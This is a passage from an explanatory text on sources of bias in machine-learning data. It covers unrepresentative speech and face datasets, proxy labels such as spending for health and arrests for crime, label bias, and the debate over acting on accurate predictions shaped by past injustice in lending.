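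FHIBE is for testing models rather than training them. Its detailed descriptions can show when a model that is less accurate for one group needs a fix other than more data. Three face-verification models, which judge whether two photographs show the same person, were less accurate for people who use the pronoun "she". Xiang and colleagues traced the difference to greater variety in this group's hairstyles. They suggest making the models robust to changes of hairstyle instead of collecting more photographs of women.

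### African speech

Several recent collections address the shortage of recorded speech in African languages. The largest is WAXAL, which researchers at Google built with African universities and organisations. *WAXAL* (Diack, Nelson and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 14,100 hours of speech in 27 languages, including about 2,340 hours of transcribed spontaneous speech. The African partners led the collection and own the data. Speakers described pictures in their own words, because people reading aloud don't speak as they do in everyday life.

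Further training on WAXAL greatly reduced errors. Diack and colleagues measured the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing or extra words for every 100 words spoken, on speakers who were not in the training data. The rate for Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser, fell from 123 to 51 on average across 19 languages. For MMS, a model designed for less-documented languages, it fell from 51 to 42. MMS could also now transcribe Dagbani and Ikposo, which it had not supported before, though with error rates of 48 and 76. MMS still makes about four errors for every ten words, so these speakers now have poor service where before they had almost none.

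Data collected to fill gaps can have similar gaps itself, as a Kenyan project shows. For *AfriVoices-KE*, Wanzare, Amol and colleagues (2026) collected about 3,000 hours of speech in five languages from roughly 4,700 people, who gave informed consent and earned 2,000 shillings ($16) for each hour of accepted recordings. The team wanted at least 15% of speakers from each of five age bands, including people over 60. Only 5% of contributors were listed as over 40, although age was missing for four in ten. About 64% had education beyond secondary school. The recording app did not work reliably on older, cheaper phones, and many participants were uneasy about giving their identity and telephone numbers. Respected local people helped with recruitment, but a speech recogniser trained on this data will still have few examples of elderly farmers with little schooling.

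Other projects differ in how they treat contributors:

- *NaijaS2ST* (2026) paid more than 250 Nigerians $15 each to record about 250 sentences.
- *The Thiomi Dataset* (2026) covers nine languages, with more than 385,000 recordings from people paid at or above local rates. A Swahili recogniser trained with this data had a word error rate of 3.24 on a public test.
- *WaxalNet* (2026), which builds on WAXAL, relied on unpaid native speakers to review its models' output and offered co-authorship to those who contributed enough.

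### Synthetic faces

Generating artificial people might avoid the cost and the consent forms. In *SynthFaces*, Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues (2026) used face-recognition software to turn about 50,000 real faces into lists of numbers, each representing a person's identity. They trained a generator to produce new lists for a chosen age, race and gender, and used it to make equal numbers for each group. Other models turned the lists into faces and placed them in scenes. After filtering, the data set had 150,000 images of about 15,000 invented people.

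A face recogniser trained on 500,000 images from an earlier stage of this process had an accuracy gap between groups of 4.3 percentage points in a test with balanced groups. Two recognisers trained on other synthetic data had gaps of 6.8 and 8.7 points, but were more accurate overall on standard tests. Balanced training data may not explain the whole improvement, because the first recogniser also used a larger network and more images than the one with the 8.7-point gap.

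When Karpukhin and colleagues asked the generator for combinations of age and race that were rare in the real data, it produced many nearly identical faces, and removing these made the final set less balanced. They acknowledge that variety within each group is limited by what the underlying models learned from their own training data. Xiang and colleagues similarly criticize bias tests that rely on synthetic images for missing the nuances of real settings.

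Suppose, for example, that 80% of a group's members repay their loans, but a bank has records of only 50 of them, of whom 36, or 72%, repaid. A generator trained on those records can produce 5,000 artificial borrowers, about 72% of whom will repay. The bank can make the group as large a share of the data set as it wants, but a model trained on that data will assign more confidence to the wrong figure. Synthetic data can balance attributes developers already know about and supply variations the generator has learned from other data, such as different lighting on the same face, but it contains no new observations of the missing people.

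Synthetic data doesn't fully avoid the problem of consent either, because the generator learns from real faces. Karpukhin and colleagues checked that the invented identities were not close copies of those faces, but they do not claim to formally guarantee privacy.

### Should people be included at all?

People who argue for collecting more data assume that those included in it will benefit. Rolf and colleagues caution that targeted collection can place an undue burden of surveillance on a group or bypass its consent. Xiang and colleagues mention the "hypervisibility" of some marginalised groups, who already face more scrutiny than others and would face even more if developers sought them out.

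*Large image datasets* (Prabhu and Birhane, 2020) examined ImageNet, a collection of web images that helped launch modern image recognition, and found pictures taken up women's skirts and voyeuristic pictures of people on beaches. Adding more pictures of an under-represented group could improve the balance of such a data set, but it would also include more people without their agreement.

Careful consent and fair pay answer much of this objection, but they don't satisfy people who object to the system itself. *The Thiomi Dataset* warns that speech recognition could help someone monitor conversations in minority languages. Speakers have some protection from automated eavesdropping until a recogniser works in their language, and a good data set removes that protection. *Swivuriso* (2025), a South African speech collection, reports safeguards against voice cloning and biometric profiling, and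 the Kenyan project forbids the use of its recordings for surveillance. But the Kenyan data also has an open licence of a kind that normally lets anyone reuse material for any purpose, so it is unclear how well the ban would hold. Withdrawal also has limits, because deleting a recording does not remove what a model has already learned from it.

Supporters of collection can reply that people who stay out of the data may still be subject to the system. When police scan a crowd with face recognition software, they scan everyone in it, including the people the software is most likely to misidentify. Testing for such errors also requires far fewer people than training does, so a data set like FHIBE can reveal a problem without a mass collection of faces.

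This reply is convincing when a system will be used on people whatever they do, but it doesn't show that the system should be used. A Dagbani speaker who wants to dictate a message benefits from better speech recognition and can choose not to use it. Someone whose calls the state monitors can't opt out, and more accurate recognition may leave them worse off. Before a developer asks people for data for that kind of system, those people need a say in whether it is built.

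## Labels that stand in for something else

A developer can gather representative data and still train a model to predict the wrong thing. Many American health systems offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex illnesses. They choose these patients using software that predicts how much each person's care will cost. The spending records may be accurate, but they are a poor guide to need if some people get less care than others for the same illness.

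As with the promotions records, whether this data is biased depends on what people use it to measure. An insurer setting prices needs to know what patients will cost, so the records suit its purpose. If a hospital uses the same records to measure need, its labels are mismeasured, which is a statistical bias. *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) makes the general point that a model can predict a recorded target well even when that target does not represent what the model's users care about.

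### Constructs, proxies and validity

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes this problem in social scientists' terms. A construct is an unobservable quality like those in Friedler and colleagues' construct space, such as a patient's need for care or a teacher's effectiveness. A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of a construct.

Measurements are reliable if repeating them gives similar results. A model that rated teachers by their pupils' test results was clearly unreliable, because it gave Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience, 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. But even a reliable measure can be consistently wrong. Construct validity is how well measurements capture the construct. Jacobs and Wallach stress that this is always a matter of degree, and that people have to argue for it from several kinds of evidence. The table applies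 five of these kinds to health spending, using results from the best-known study of the problem, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues.

| Kind of validity | Question | Spending as a measure of need |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the measurements look plausible? | Yes, because sicker people cost more on average |
| Content | Do they capture the whole construct and nothing else? | No, because spending also depends on access to care |
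| Convergent | Do they agree with measures already known to be valid? | Agreement with other cost-based scores would prove little |
| Discriminant | Do they vary with something they shouldn't? | Equally ill Black and white patients had different costs |
| Predictive | Do they predict related facts that the measure leaves out? | Patients with equal predicted costs were not equally ill |

### Who qualifies for extra care?

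Obermeyer and colleagues studied a commercial algorithm that uses a year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, to predict the next year's total medical spending. It does not use race. *Common healthcare algorithm biased, reduces care for black patients*, in Becker's Hospital Review, cites *The Wall Street Journal* in identifying the algorithm as a product of Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this kind to about 200 million Americans a year. At the hospital in the study, patients at or above the 97th percentile of predicted risk qualified for the programme automatically. For other patients above the 55th percentile, the hospital asked their doctors to consider enrolling them.

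The sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all insured, from 2013 to 2015. The researchers used medical records to check how ill patients with the same score were. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

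An audit against the recorded labels would have found almost nothing wrong. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. Comparing average spending would not have revealed the problem either, because Black patients in the sample cost more than white patients, $8,442 a year against $7,540. They were also sicker, with an average of 1.9 chronic conditions against 1.2. The problem appears only when comparing patients with the same number of chronic conditions, among whom Black patients cost $1,801 less a year.

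Obermeyer and colleagues point to two possible causes of this gap from earlier research, though they did not test them. Poverty makes care harder to reach even for people with insurance, who may lack transport, time off work or childcare. Race can also affect care directly, through discrimination by doctors or patients' distrust of them. In an experiment in Oakland that assigned Black patients to doctors at random, those with a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care.

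To measure the gap's effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing the healthiest white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This shows how large the disparity was, but it isn't a forecast of what a better algorithm would achieve, because the simulation used illness already in the records and an algorithm would have to predict it.

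Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had chosen at random among people with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, and chance could explain the difference.

### The same model with another label

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. The table describes the roughly 3% of patients that each model scored highest.

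| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The patients selected also accounted for less of the spending. A hospital that runs the programme to save money might see that as a drawback. But Obermeyer and colleagues note that such programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies, and that they increase some other costs, such as primary care.

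The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on its own data, covering 3,695,943 patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers suggested replacing the label with an index that combined health and cost, while keeping the same sample, features and training process. The new label cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers and the manufacturer planned to use the results in a later version of the algorithm.

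Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, propose a metric for detecting such problems in the data itself. It uses a learning curve, which shows how a model's performance changes as its training data grows. They applied it to the same three labels with 1,024 patients, 3% of the data. *Advancing health equity in proactive health management*, published in June 2026, reports that researchers still often use medical spending or the number of visits as a proxy for health, because health itself is hard to measure.

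### Arrest as a proxy for crime

American courts use risk scores to help decide whom to release before trial. A court wants to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but its records show only whether police arrested the person again. COMPAS, a widely studied scoring system, defines reoffending as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years". Jacobs and Wallach point out that this counts false arrests and omits every crime that leads to no arrest. COMPAS scores would probably agree with those of other systems that rely on arrests, but this would show only that the systems all use arrests to stand in for crimes.

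The errors matter most for fairness when they differ between groups. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) cites a study of Seattle, where police were more likely to arrest Black people who delivered drugs than white people who did the same, because they concentrated on certain areas. Another study used the movement of mobile phones to measure speeding, and found that police issued tickets at different rates in different neighbourhoods for the same amount of speeding.

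Suppose that 20% of people in district A and 24% in district B commit some offence in a given year, and that police arrest 30% of the offenders in A and 50% in B. They then arrest 6% of A's residents and 12% of B's. The arrest rate in B is twice as high, and this ratio has two parts:

ratio of arrest rates (2) = ratio of offending rates (1.2) × ratio of offenders' chances of arrest (1.67)

The 1.67 comes from mismeasurement, so a perfect count of offences would remove it but leave the 1.2. The 1.67 can grow if the police send more patrols wherever they have already made arrests. The 1.2 is societal bias if B's residents offend more because the district is poorer and has worse schools.

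Even a perfect measure of illness would show a gap, because the Black patients in the hospital's sample were sicker on average. A care programme that used an accurate record of that gap would give more help to the group that is worse off, whereas a bail court that used an accurate record of the difference in offending would keep more of B's residents in jail.

Splitting a real ratio in this way requires an independent estimate of how many people offend. Phone data can provide one for speeding, but few crimes leave a comparable record. The ratio of arrest chances may also differ between offences, so a figure for drug deliveries may not hold for assault. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) cites research that questions whether arrest is an equally valid proxy for offending across racial groups, and warns that an algorithm can pass a test of group fairness while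 predicting the wrong quantity.

### What biased labels do to predictions

Label bias means that errors in the labels are more frequent for some groups, or run in a different direction. Favier and colleagues work out its effect when the chance of an error depends only on a person's group and true outcome. Let m be the chance that someone with the outcome gets a label without it, and u the chance of the opposite error. Then, within each group:

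recorded probability = u + (1 − m − u) × true probability

This is a straight line. The errors change nothing else, so the number of people in the group and all their recorded features stay the same.

In the earlier example of wrong labels, assessors marked 40% of group B's qualified members as unqualified and never made the opposite mistake, so m is 0.4 and u is 0. For the members with strong and weak work histories, the labels change as follows:

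| Members of B | Truly qualified | Recorded as qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Strong history | 80% | 48% |
| Weak history | 20% | 12% |
| All | 50% | 30% |

As with selection bias, a model trained on this data ranks B's members correctly among themselves but too low relative to group A. An employer that gains as much from a good hire as it loses from a bad one should hire anyone with at least a 50% chance of being qualified. For members of B, the model's estimate reaches 50% only when the true chance is 83%, because 0.6 × 83% is about 50%.

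Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, prove that labels of this kind raise the hiring threshold for the disadvantaged group (B) and reduce the employer's payoff, because the employer turns away people worth hiring. In their model, an employer that sets a separate threshold for each group makes the same decisions about the advantaged group (A) as it would with accurate labels. If B is small, the employer loses little and has little reason to pay for better labels.

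As in the hiring story, more records from the same assessors would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong figure, 48% instead of 80% for people with strong histories. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of height on dating websites. Men exaggerate their height more than women do, so even data from a million profiles would overstate the height difference between the sexes.

All this assumes that the assessors' errors don't depend on the features. If the assessors mark down mainly people with career gaps, for example, the model will learn to associate such gaps with poor ability and may rank B's members wrongly as well.

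### When extra features do harm

Developers often give a model every feature they have, expecting it to ignore the useless ones. But Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that when the label is a proxy, adding a feature can improve predictions of the proxy while making predictions of the true outcome worse.

Take two areas where people behave alike. In each, half the residents commit an offence in 80% of years and the other half in 20% of years. Police arrest half of offenders in the first area but only a tenth in the second. These are the invented figures for residents whom police did not arrest last year:

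| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of offending this year | 44% | 49% |
| Chance of arrest this year | 22% | 5% |

A clean record is better evidence of good behaviour in the heavily policed area, where police catch half of all offenders. People with clean records there are therefore slightly less likely to offend than people with clean records in the other area, but much more likely to be arrested if they do. A model that uses people's addresses to predict arrest will therefore rate them as the greater risk. Without the address, it would give people with clean records in both areas the same score, which is closer to the truth.

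Zanger-Tishler and colleagues turn this into a rule. Developers should leave out a feature if, among people who are alike in all the model's other features, it is correlated with the proxy in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. The proof covers predictions that are linear in that feature. If the label's errors are random and unrelated to any feature, more information helps, as the usual advice says.

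Developers can check how an input correlates with the proxy, but usually not how it correlates with the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used 25,918 felony cases from an American county. The data included later arrests but not later offending, so they had to simulate the offending. Leaving out whether an arrest took place in a heavily policed area improved predictions under some assumptions about how location relates to offending, and made them worse under others.

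The researchers could run a better test on health data, using a synthetic version of the hospital records that Obermeyer and colleagues released. They trained two models to predict costs. One used 150 features, including past costs, age, sex and race, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. Among the patients each model selected, they then counted those who had at least three chronic diseases the following year. The smaller model found more of these patients at every programme size, and it also selected more Black patients. A hospital that has only cost labels can therefore reduce the harm by removing features that predict spending better than illness.

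### Finding a better label

The more direct remedy is to replace the label. Radiologists grade X-rays of arthritic knees for severity, and Black patients often report more pain than white patients whose knees have the same grade. The extra pain could come from outside the knee, for instance from stress, or from problems in the knee that the grades miss. In *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) trained a model on knee X-rays, using patients' own reports of pain as labels instead of radiologists' grades. The grades accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain, while the model's scores accounted for 43%. Much of the unexplained pain therefore had visible signs in the knee that the standard grades missed. The model's success also depended partly on the diversity of the patients in its training data.

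Asking patients about pain takes fairly little work, but other labels take more. Insurers already hold spending data, while a measure of illness requires someone to link claims to medical records and decide which conditions count. Obermeyer and colleagues say that producing new labels takes deep knowledge of the field and room to experiment. They also stress that there is no single, precise way to measure health.

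When relabelling everyone is too expensive, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest obtaining the true label for a smaller group and checking which features help predict it. A small group can also be used to estimate the size of the error. Suppose the employer carefully reassesses a random 200 of the 700 members of B whom its assessors marked as unqualified, and finds that 57 are qualified. At that rate, about 200 of the 700 were marked wrongly, and the estimated share of B that is qualified rises from 30% to 50%, with a margin of error of about 4 points. The check works only if the new assessors don't share the old ones' prejudices.

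A better label may still be flawed. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine*, published in July 2026, notes that recorded diagnoses can reflect clinicians' judgement and a lack of resources as well as disease. In the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, Black patients made 4.3 outpatient visits a year, against 4.9 for white patients, so doctors may have missed more of the Black patients' illnesses. If so, the count of chronic conditions understates the gap in health, and a model trained on it still ranks Black patients too low. Laboratory tests depend less on a doctor's opinion, but instruments can be biased too. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, are less accurate for some racial groups than for others.

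For most crime, no better label than arrests exists. A survey can estimate how many people in a city use drugs, but it can't show what a particular defendant did. Developers can leave out features such as neighbourhood, or test how their conclusions change under different assumptions about unrecorded crime, but neither step makes arrests a measure of offending. A court could instead predict something it records directly, such as whether a defendant returns for trial, though it would have that label only for defendants it released.

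## Accurate records of an unjust society

Data can contain societal bias even when the sample matches the target population and the labels measure what they should. Groups may differ in the records because past or present injustice has made them differ in fact.

In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, Hellman (2020) expects the errors that injustice causes in data to become rarer as data collection improves. Accurate records of injustice would remain, and critics of biased data have given them much less attention.

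### A loan book without errors

Suppose banks once refused mortgages to group B, as American lenders did under redlining. Families in group A bought houses, the houses rose in value, and parents passed some of the gain to their children. Today the two groups earn the same and are equally careful with money, but 80% of A's loan applicants have savings, compared with 40% of B's.

While the loan runs, a quarter of the borrowers in each group lose their job or fall ill. Of these, all those without savings default, but only one in five of those with savings does. The chance of default is therefore 25% without savings and 5% with them, regardless of group. The bank earns $150 on each repaid loan and loses $850 on each default. It would lose money on average by lending to anyone whose chance of default is above 15%, so it lends only to people with savings.

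| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| With savings, and so approved | 800 | 400 |
| Would default if everyone got a loan | 9% | 17% |
| Would repay, but refused | 150 | 450 |
| False negative rate | 16% | 54% |

These numbers are invented, but the bank's records in the example contain no mistakes, so more or better records would not change the numbers. The bank treats people with the same savings alike, yet it approves B's members half as often and refuses more than half of the B members who would have repaid.

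An accurate generalisation about the groups can also mislead. B's applicants default almost twice as often as A's, but this isn't true among people with savings, and it would stop being true overall if B's savings caught up with A's. Someone who hears the generalisation may take it for a fact about B's character and expect it to hold wherever they meet members of B. A loan officer who applies the 17% figure to a member of B with savings overestimates that person's risk more than threefold.

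### Why deleting the group column rarely helps

Removing group membership from the data, the obvious remedy, has no effect in the example because the group column adds no information for a model that already uses savings.

Now suppose the bank doesn't record savings. A model with the group column predicts a 9% risk for everyone in A and 17% for everyone in B, so it approves all of A and none of B. The developer deletes the column but keeps the applicants' addresses. Because of the old mortgage rules, 90% of B lives in the north of the city and 90% of A in the south. The default rate is 16.2% in the north and 9.8% in the south, so the new model refuses everyone in the north, which is 90% of B and 10% of A.

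Deleting addresses as well may not be enough, because many weak clues can add up to a strong one. Suppose five features are each twice as common in group B as in group A and otherwise unrelated to one another. If the groups are the same size, someone with all five is 32 times as likely to belong to B as to A, a probability of 97%. Computer scientists call this redundant encoding, because the remaining columns still contain information about group membership.

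*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) proposes a test for such hidden dependence. An auditor measures how much each feature contributed to each of the model's decisions, then trains a second model to predict people's group from those contributions. If the predictions are better than chance, the original model treats the groups differently, even if it approves them at the same rate. The test would also flag the bank's model that uses only savings, because savings are twice as common in A. The test can show that a model's decisions depend on different things in different groups, but someone still has to judge whether that is acceptable.

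In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) doubt that it is worthwhile to look for proxies for group membership and delete them. Nearly every predictive feature is correlated with group membership to some degree, and some of these features, such as education in hiring, are legitimate grounds for a decision.

Deleting a protected attribute such as sex from the data can also hurt the people the deletion is meant to protect. In Broward County, Florida, fewer than 50% of women with a COMPAS risk score of seven reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men with the same score. Women with a seven reoffended about as often as men with a five. A court that ignored sex would detain some women who were less of a risk than men it released. For this reason, Wisconsin uses separate risk assessment tools for women and men.

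Corbett-Davies and Goel compare redlining to a deliberate use of coarse information. A bank that scores people only by neighbourhood can be right about the default rate in every neighbourhood and still turn away creditworthy people in the poorer ones. In the example, replacing addresses with savings raises B's approval rate from 10% to 40% and the bank's profit from $52,000 to $120,000. Such large gains for both sides are a good reason to look for better features before debating the ethics of accurate predictions. But the gap in approval rates between 80% and 40% remains, and no further feature of this kind will remove it.

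### Word associations and the census

Models also learn the results of injustice from ordinary text, which has no column for group membership that could be deleted. The early evidence comes from word embeddings, which turn each word into a list of numbers so that words used in similar ways have similar lists. The list for "France", for example, is similar to those for "Austria" and "Italy".

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, tested an embedding trained on web text and found that it reproduced associations psychologists had found in people. Some were harmless, such as those about insects and flowers, and some were prejudices about race or gender. Others, which Caliskan and colleagues call "veridical", reflected the actual distribution of men and women across careers.

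Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, measured how well the associations match the facts. They calculated whether the name of each occupation on a list lay closer to words for women or to words for men in an embedding trained on Google News, then compared the results with women's share of each occupation in 2015. That share accounted for 46% of the variation in the associations, and the names of occupations with about as many women as men were about equally close to both sets of words.

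The pattern also held in the past. Garg and colleagues used separate embeddings for each decade from 1910 to 1990, and in every decade the gender associations of occupations correlated with women's share of those jobs at the time. From the 1950s to the 1990s, the average association with men weakened as women entered more of these jobs. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) reports a correlation of 0.57 for 62 occupations in the United Kingdom. *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps* (2026) extends the comparison to tweets from American states and 99 countries, and finds that some gender biases in language are associated with gender gaps in opportunity and status.

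Embeddings like these are much simpler than today's large language models. The newer models also learn from large bodies of text, so they could learn the same regularities, but these studies can't show how much those regularities affect a chatbot's advice about a job applicant.

The embedding seems to have followed stereotypes more closely than it followed the labour market. Garg and colleagues also had online workers rate how stereotypically male or female each occupation was. Across the same occupations, these ratings accounted for 66% of the variation in the embedding's associations, and women's actual share accounted for 41%. When the researchers put both into one analysis, only the ratings remained statistically significant. If the embedding placed an occupation closer to women than the census would predict, people tended to rate it as more female than predicted too. The raters may not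 have been typical Americans, however.

As with the image search for "CEO", better data could correct the part of an association that is inaccurate, but not the part that reflects a real inequality. Many associations have no corresponding statistic to check them against. Garg and colleagues give the example of "honorable" lying near "man" and "submissive" near "woman".

Even an association that matches the census may be of little use for a particular decision. Women's share of engineers is the probability that a randomly chosen engineer is a woman. An employer wants to know whether a particular woman who has applied is a good engineer, and the share is almost no help in judging that.

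### The argument for acting on accurate predictions

In lending, though, the prediction does answer the decision-maker's question. Someone who defends the bank in the example could argue from three premises:

- The prediction is accurate.
- The bank did not cause the injustice behind it.
- A less accurate decision would harm someone.

On this view, the bank should act on its predictions and leave the injustice to governments.

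Corbett-Davies and Goel offer a careful defence of accuracy. They would have decision-makers estimate each person's risk as well as they can, using group membership if it helps, and then apply one cut-off to everyone. The cut-off comes from weighing costs against benefits. If preventing a crime is worth b and detaining someone costs c, a court should detain a defendant when:

chance of a crime ≥ c / b

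If preventing a crime does twice as much good as detaining someone does harm, the cut-off is 50%. Moving it for one group would mean detaining people whose detention does more harm than good, or releasing people whose detention would do more good than harm. Corbett-Davies and Goel add that the group itself would often bear much of the harm. For instance, most victims of violent crime know their attacker, and many of the effects of a default fall on the borrower's community.

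They also deny that unequal error rates reveal a double standard. The bank applies the same rule to everyone, but its false negative rates are 16% and 54% because more of B's members are on the wrong side of the cut-off. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, show that a related problem affects tests that compare how often decisions succeed. Two groups of borrowers held to the same cut-off may repay at different rates just because risk is spread differently within each group. Using data on 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina, they found that this can make such a test misleading in practice.

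The bank is right that people without savings have a 25% chance of default, yet three-quarters of those it refuses for lacking savings would have repaid. A risk estimate can be accurate for a group of people who share certain recorded features, as the neighbourhood model's was, but other features would group the same people differently. A bank that defends its decisions as accurate therefore needs to show that it has looked for better information.

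American employment law requires something similar. From 1955 the Duke Power Company required a high school diploma for promotion, which ruled out many Black employees. Corbett-Davies and Goel recount that the Supreme Court ruled the requirement illegal in 1971, whatever the company had intended, because it had little to do with job performance. If the work had needed a diploma, the same disparity would have been lawful.

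### Compounding injustice

Sometimes the decision-maker did cause the injustice. A bank may be old enough to have refused mortgages to B's grandparents itself. Hellman (2017), in *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice*, discusses a 1969 case in which an American appeals court prohibited a seniority system that kept Black workers out of a company's better-paid jobs. The court reasoned that a system that carries past discrimination into the present is itself ongoing discrimination, unless safety and efficiency require the system.

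Hellman's own principle also covers decision-makers who did not cause the original injustice. Someone compounds an injustice if they take it, or its immediate effects, as their reason for acting, and thereby make its harm worse or more lasting. One example is Amy, whose partner abuses her. Abused women are more likely to die in the coming year, so a life insurer that prices accurately will charge her more. The insurer did not abuse Amy, but it adds a financial harm by using the abuse to set her premium.

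In another example, Aliyah went to a school that the state unjustly underfunded, and employers reject her because she lacks the skills they want. Hellman considers an employer less responsible than the state, but still partly responsible, because the employer chooses what to look for and how much weight to give it.

Switching to other features may not avoid the problem. Hellman imagines a lender that stops using income because discrimination has lowered Black applicants' pay. The lender uses credit history, health and marital status instead, but years of low pay may have affected those too.

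The bank in the loan example compounds injustice in this sense. It refuses people because they have no savings, and many of B's members have none because earlier lenders shut their families out of housing. If the loans are for buying homes, refusal also keeps those families from building wealth the way A's families did. The next generation of B's applicants will then have less saved, and a bank using an accurate model will refuse them too.

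For Hellman, this counts against a decision, but other reasons can outweigh it. A hospital can require its surgeons to be skilled, no matter why an applicant lacks skill. Hellman goes further on one point of law, arguing in *Sex, Causation, and Algorithms* that courts should ask why sex predicts the trait in question. If prior injustice is the likely reason, they should presume that using sex is prohibited. Under this test, Wisconsin couldn't justify using sex just by showing that it improves predictions. A court would also ask why women reoffend less.

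A critic could reply that the principle applies too broadly. Injustice has affected most people's skills, debts and illnesses to some degree, and a lender can rarely trace its effect in any one case. One applicant may lack savings because a bank turned her grandparents away, and another because he gambled. This is a serious problem for individual decisions but less serious for policies, because the bank knows that its savings rule excludes 60% of group B and 20% of group A, and it can find out why.

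Zajko objects to treating accurate prediction as neutral. He calls much of today's AI "conservative", meaning that it preserves existing social arrangements, whatever its designers' politics. He doesn't think preserving them is always wrong, but he objects that it has become the default, while people who want change have to justify themselves.

The premise about causation is therefore not enough to defend the bank. If the bank did not cause the injustice, it isn't to blame for the past, but it may still share responsibility for prolonging the harm. Whether it should lend to more of B's members depends on how the extra loans would affect them.

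### What happens to the riskier borrowers

A loan helps someone who repays it and can damage someone who doesn't. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, built this into a simple model of lending. If a borrower has a chance ρ of repaying, their credit score changes on average by:

change in score = 75ρ − 150(1 − ρ)

A borrower's credit score rises 75 points if they repay and falls 150 if they default, so lending raises scores on average only if the chance of repayment is above 67%. The bank needs a higher chance because a default costs it several times what a repaid loan earns. If a default costs four times as much, the chance of repayment must be at least 80% for the bank to avoid losing money on average.

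| Chance of repaying | Bank | Borrower's score, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Above 80% | Gains | Rises |
| 67% to 80% | Loses | Rises |
| Below 67% | Loses | Falls |

Lending to people with scores in the middle range helps them but loses the bank money. Lending to people with scores below that range hurts both them and the bank. If a bank must approve the same share of people from two groups, and one group has much lower scores, it may have to lend to many people in the lowest range.

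Liu and colleagues applied the model to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, comparing Black and white borrowers. At a ratio of four to one, lending to both groups at equal rates lowered the Black group's average score. Seeking profit alone did not lower it, and neither did a rule that gave people who would repay the same chance of a loan in both groups. At ten to one, the bank lent so cautiously to everyone that none of these policies lowered the Black group's average.

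The repayment rates are real, but the gains and losses in score are assumptions, and nobody made or refused a loan for the study. The model follows only one round of lending. It also assumes that refusal leaves a score unchanged, so the harm of refusal shows up only as a growing gap between groups. Liu and colleagues also show that equal rates are less likely to do harm if the bank has been underestimating the disadvantaged group. An argument against equal rates that holds for accurate data may therefore fail when the data has statistical bias.

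In the invented loan example, B's applicants without savings have a 75% chance of repaying, which puts them in the middle range. On average, the bank would lose $100 on each of them, and their scores would rise by about 19 points. A less accurate decision here mainly harms the bank, but a quarter of these borrowers would default and lose 150 points each.

The calculation for the bank can change over repeated rounds of lending. *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019) simulated many rounds and found that a lender with no fairness rule left the disadvantaged group stagnant while the advantaged group prospered. When the lender selected both groups at equal rates, the advantaged group did worse for a time, but both groups ended up better off. According to the paper, such results depend on the task and the starting conditions.

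Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) work out some of those conditions in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*. Lending to an applicant exactly at the bank's break-even point costs the bank nothing today. If those who repay become safer customers, the bank gains when they return. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that a lender in this position should not ignore fairness or give it only slight weight. Once people's scores have responded, some fairer policy will be at least as good for both the lender and the worse-off group, and better for one of them.

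That proof covers rules that never lower any group's approval rate. If a rule also refuses more of the advantaged group, the lender benefits overall only if its gain from one group exceeds its loss from the other. Simulations with the same credit data gave a similar result, with policies that put a small weight on fairness doing worse than fairer ones.

Valdrighi and colleagues also find a problem with using accuracy as the goal. A lender that tries to minimise both wrong refusals and wrong approvals can become more accurate when borrowers default and their prospects worsen, because people whose scores have collapsed are easy to classify.

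A less accurate decision usually leaves someone worse off when it is made. Whether it harms the disadvantaged group depends on how likely the extra borrowers are to repay, and whether it harms the lender depends on what repayment does for them later. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a single cut-off as a starting point and accept that different lending standards for different groups might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run.

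### When should selection rates be equal?

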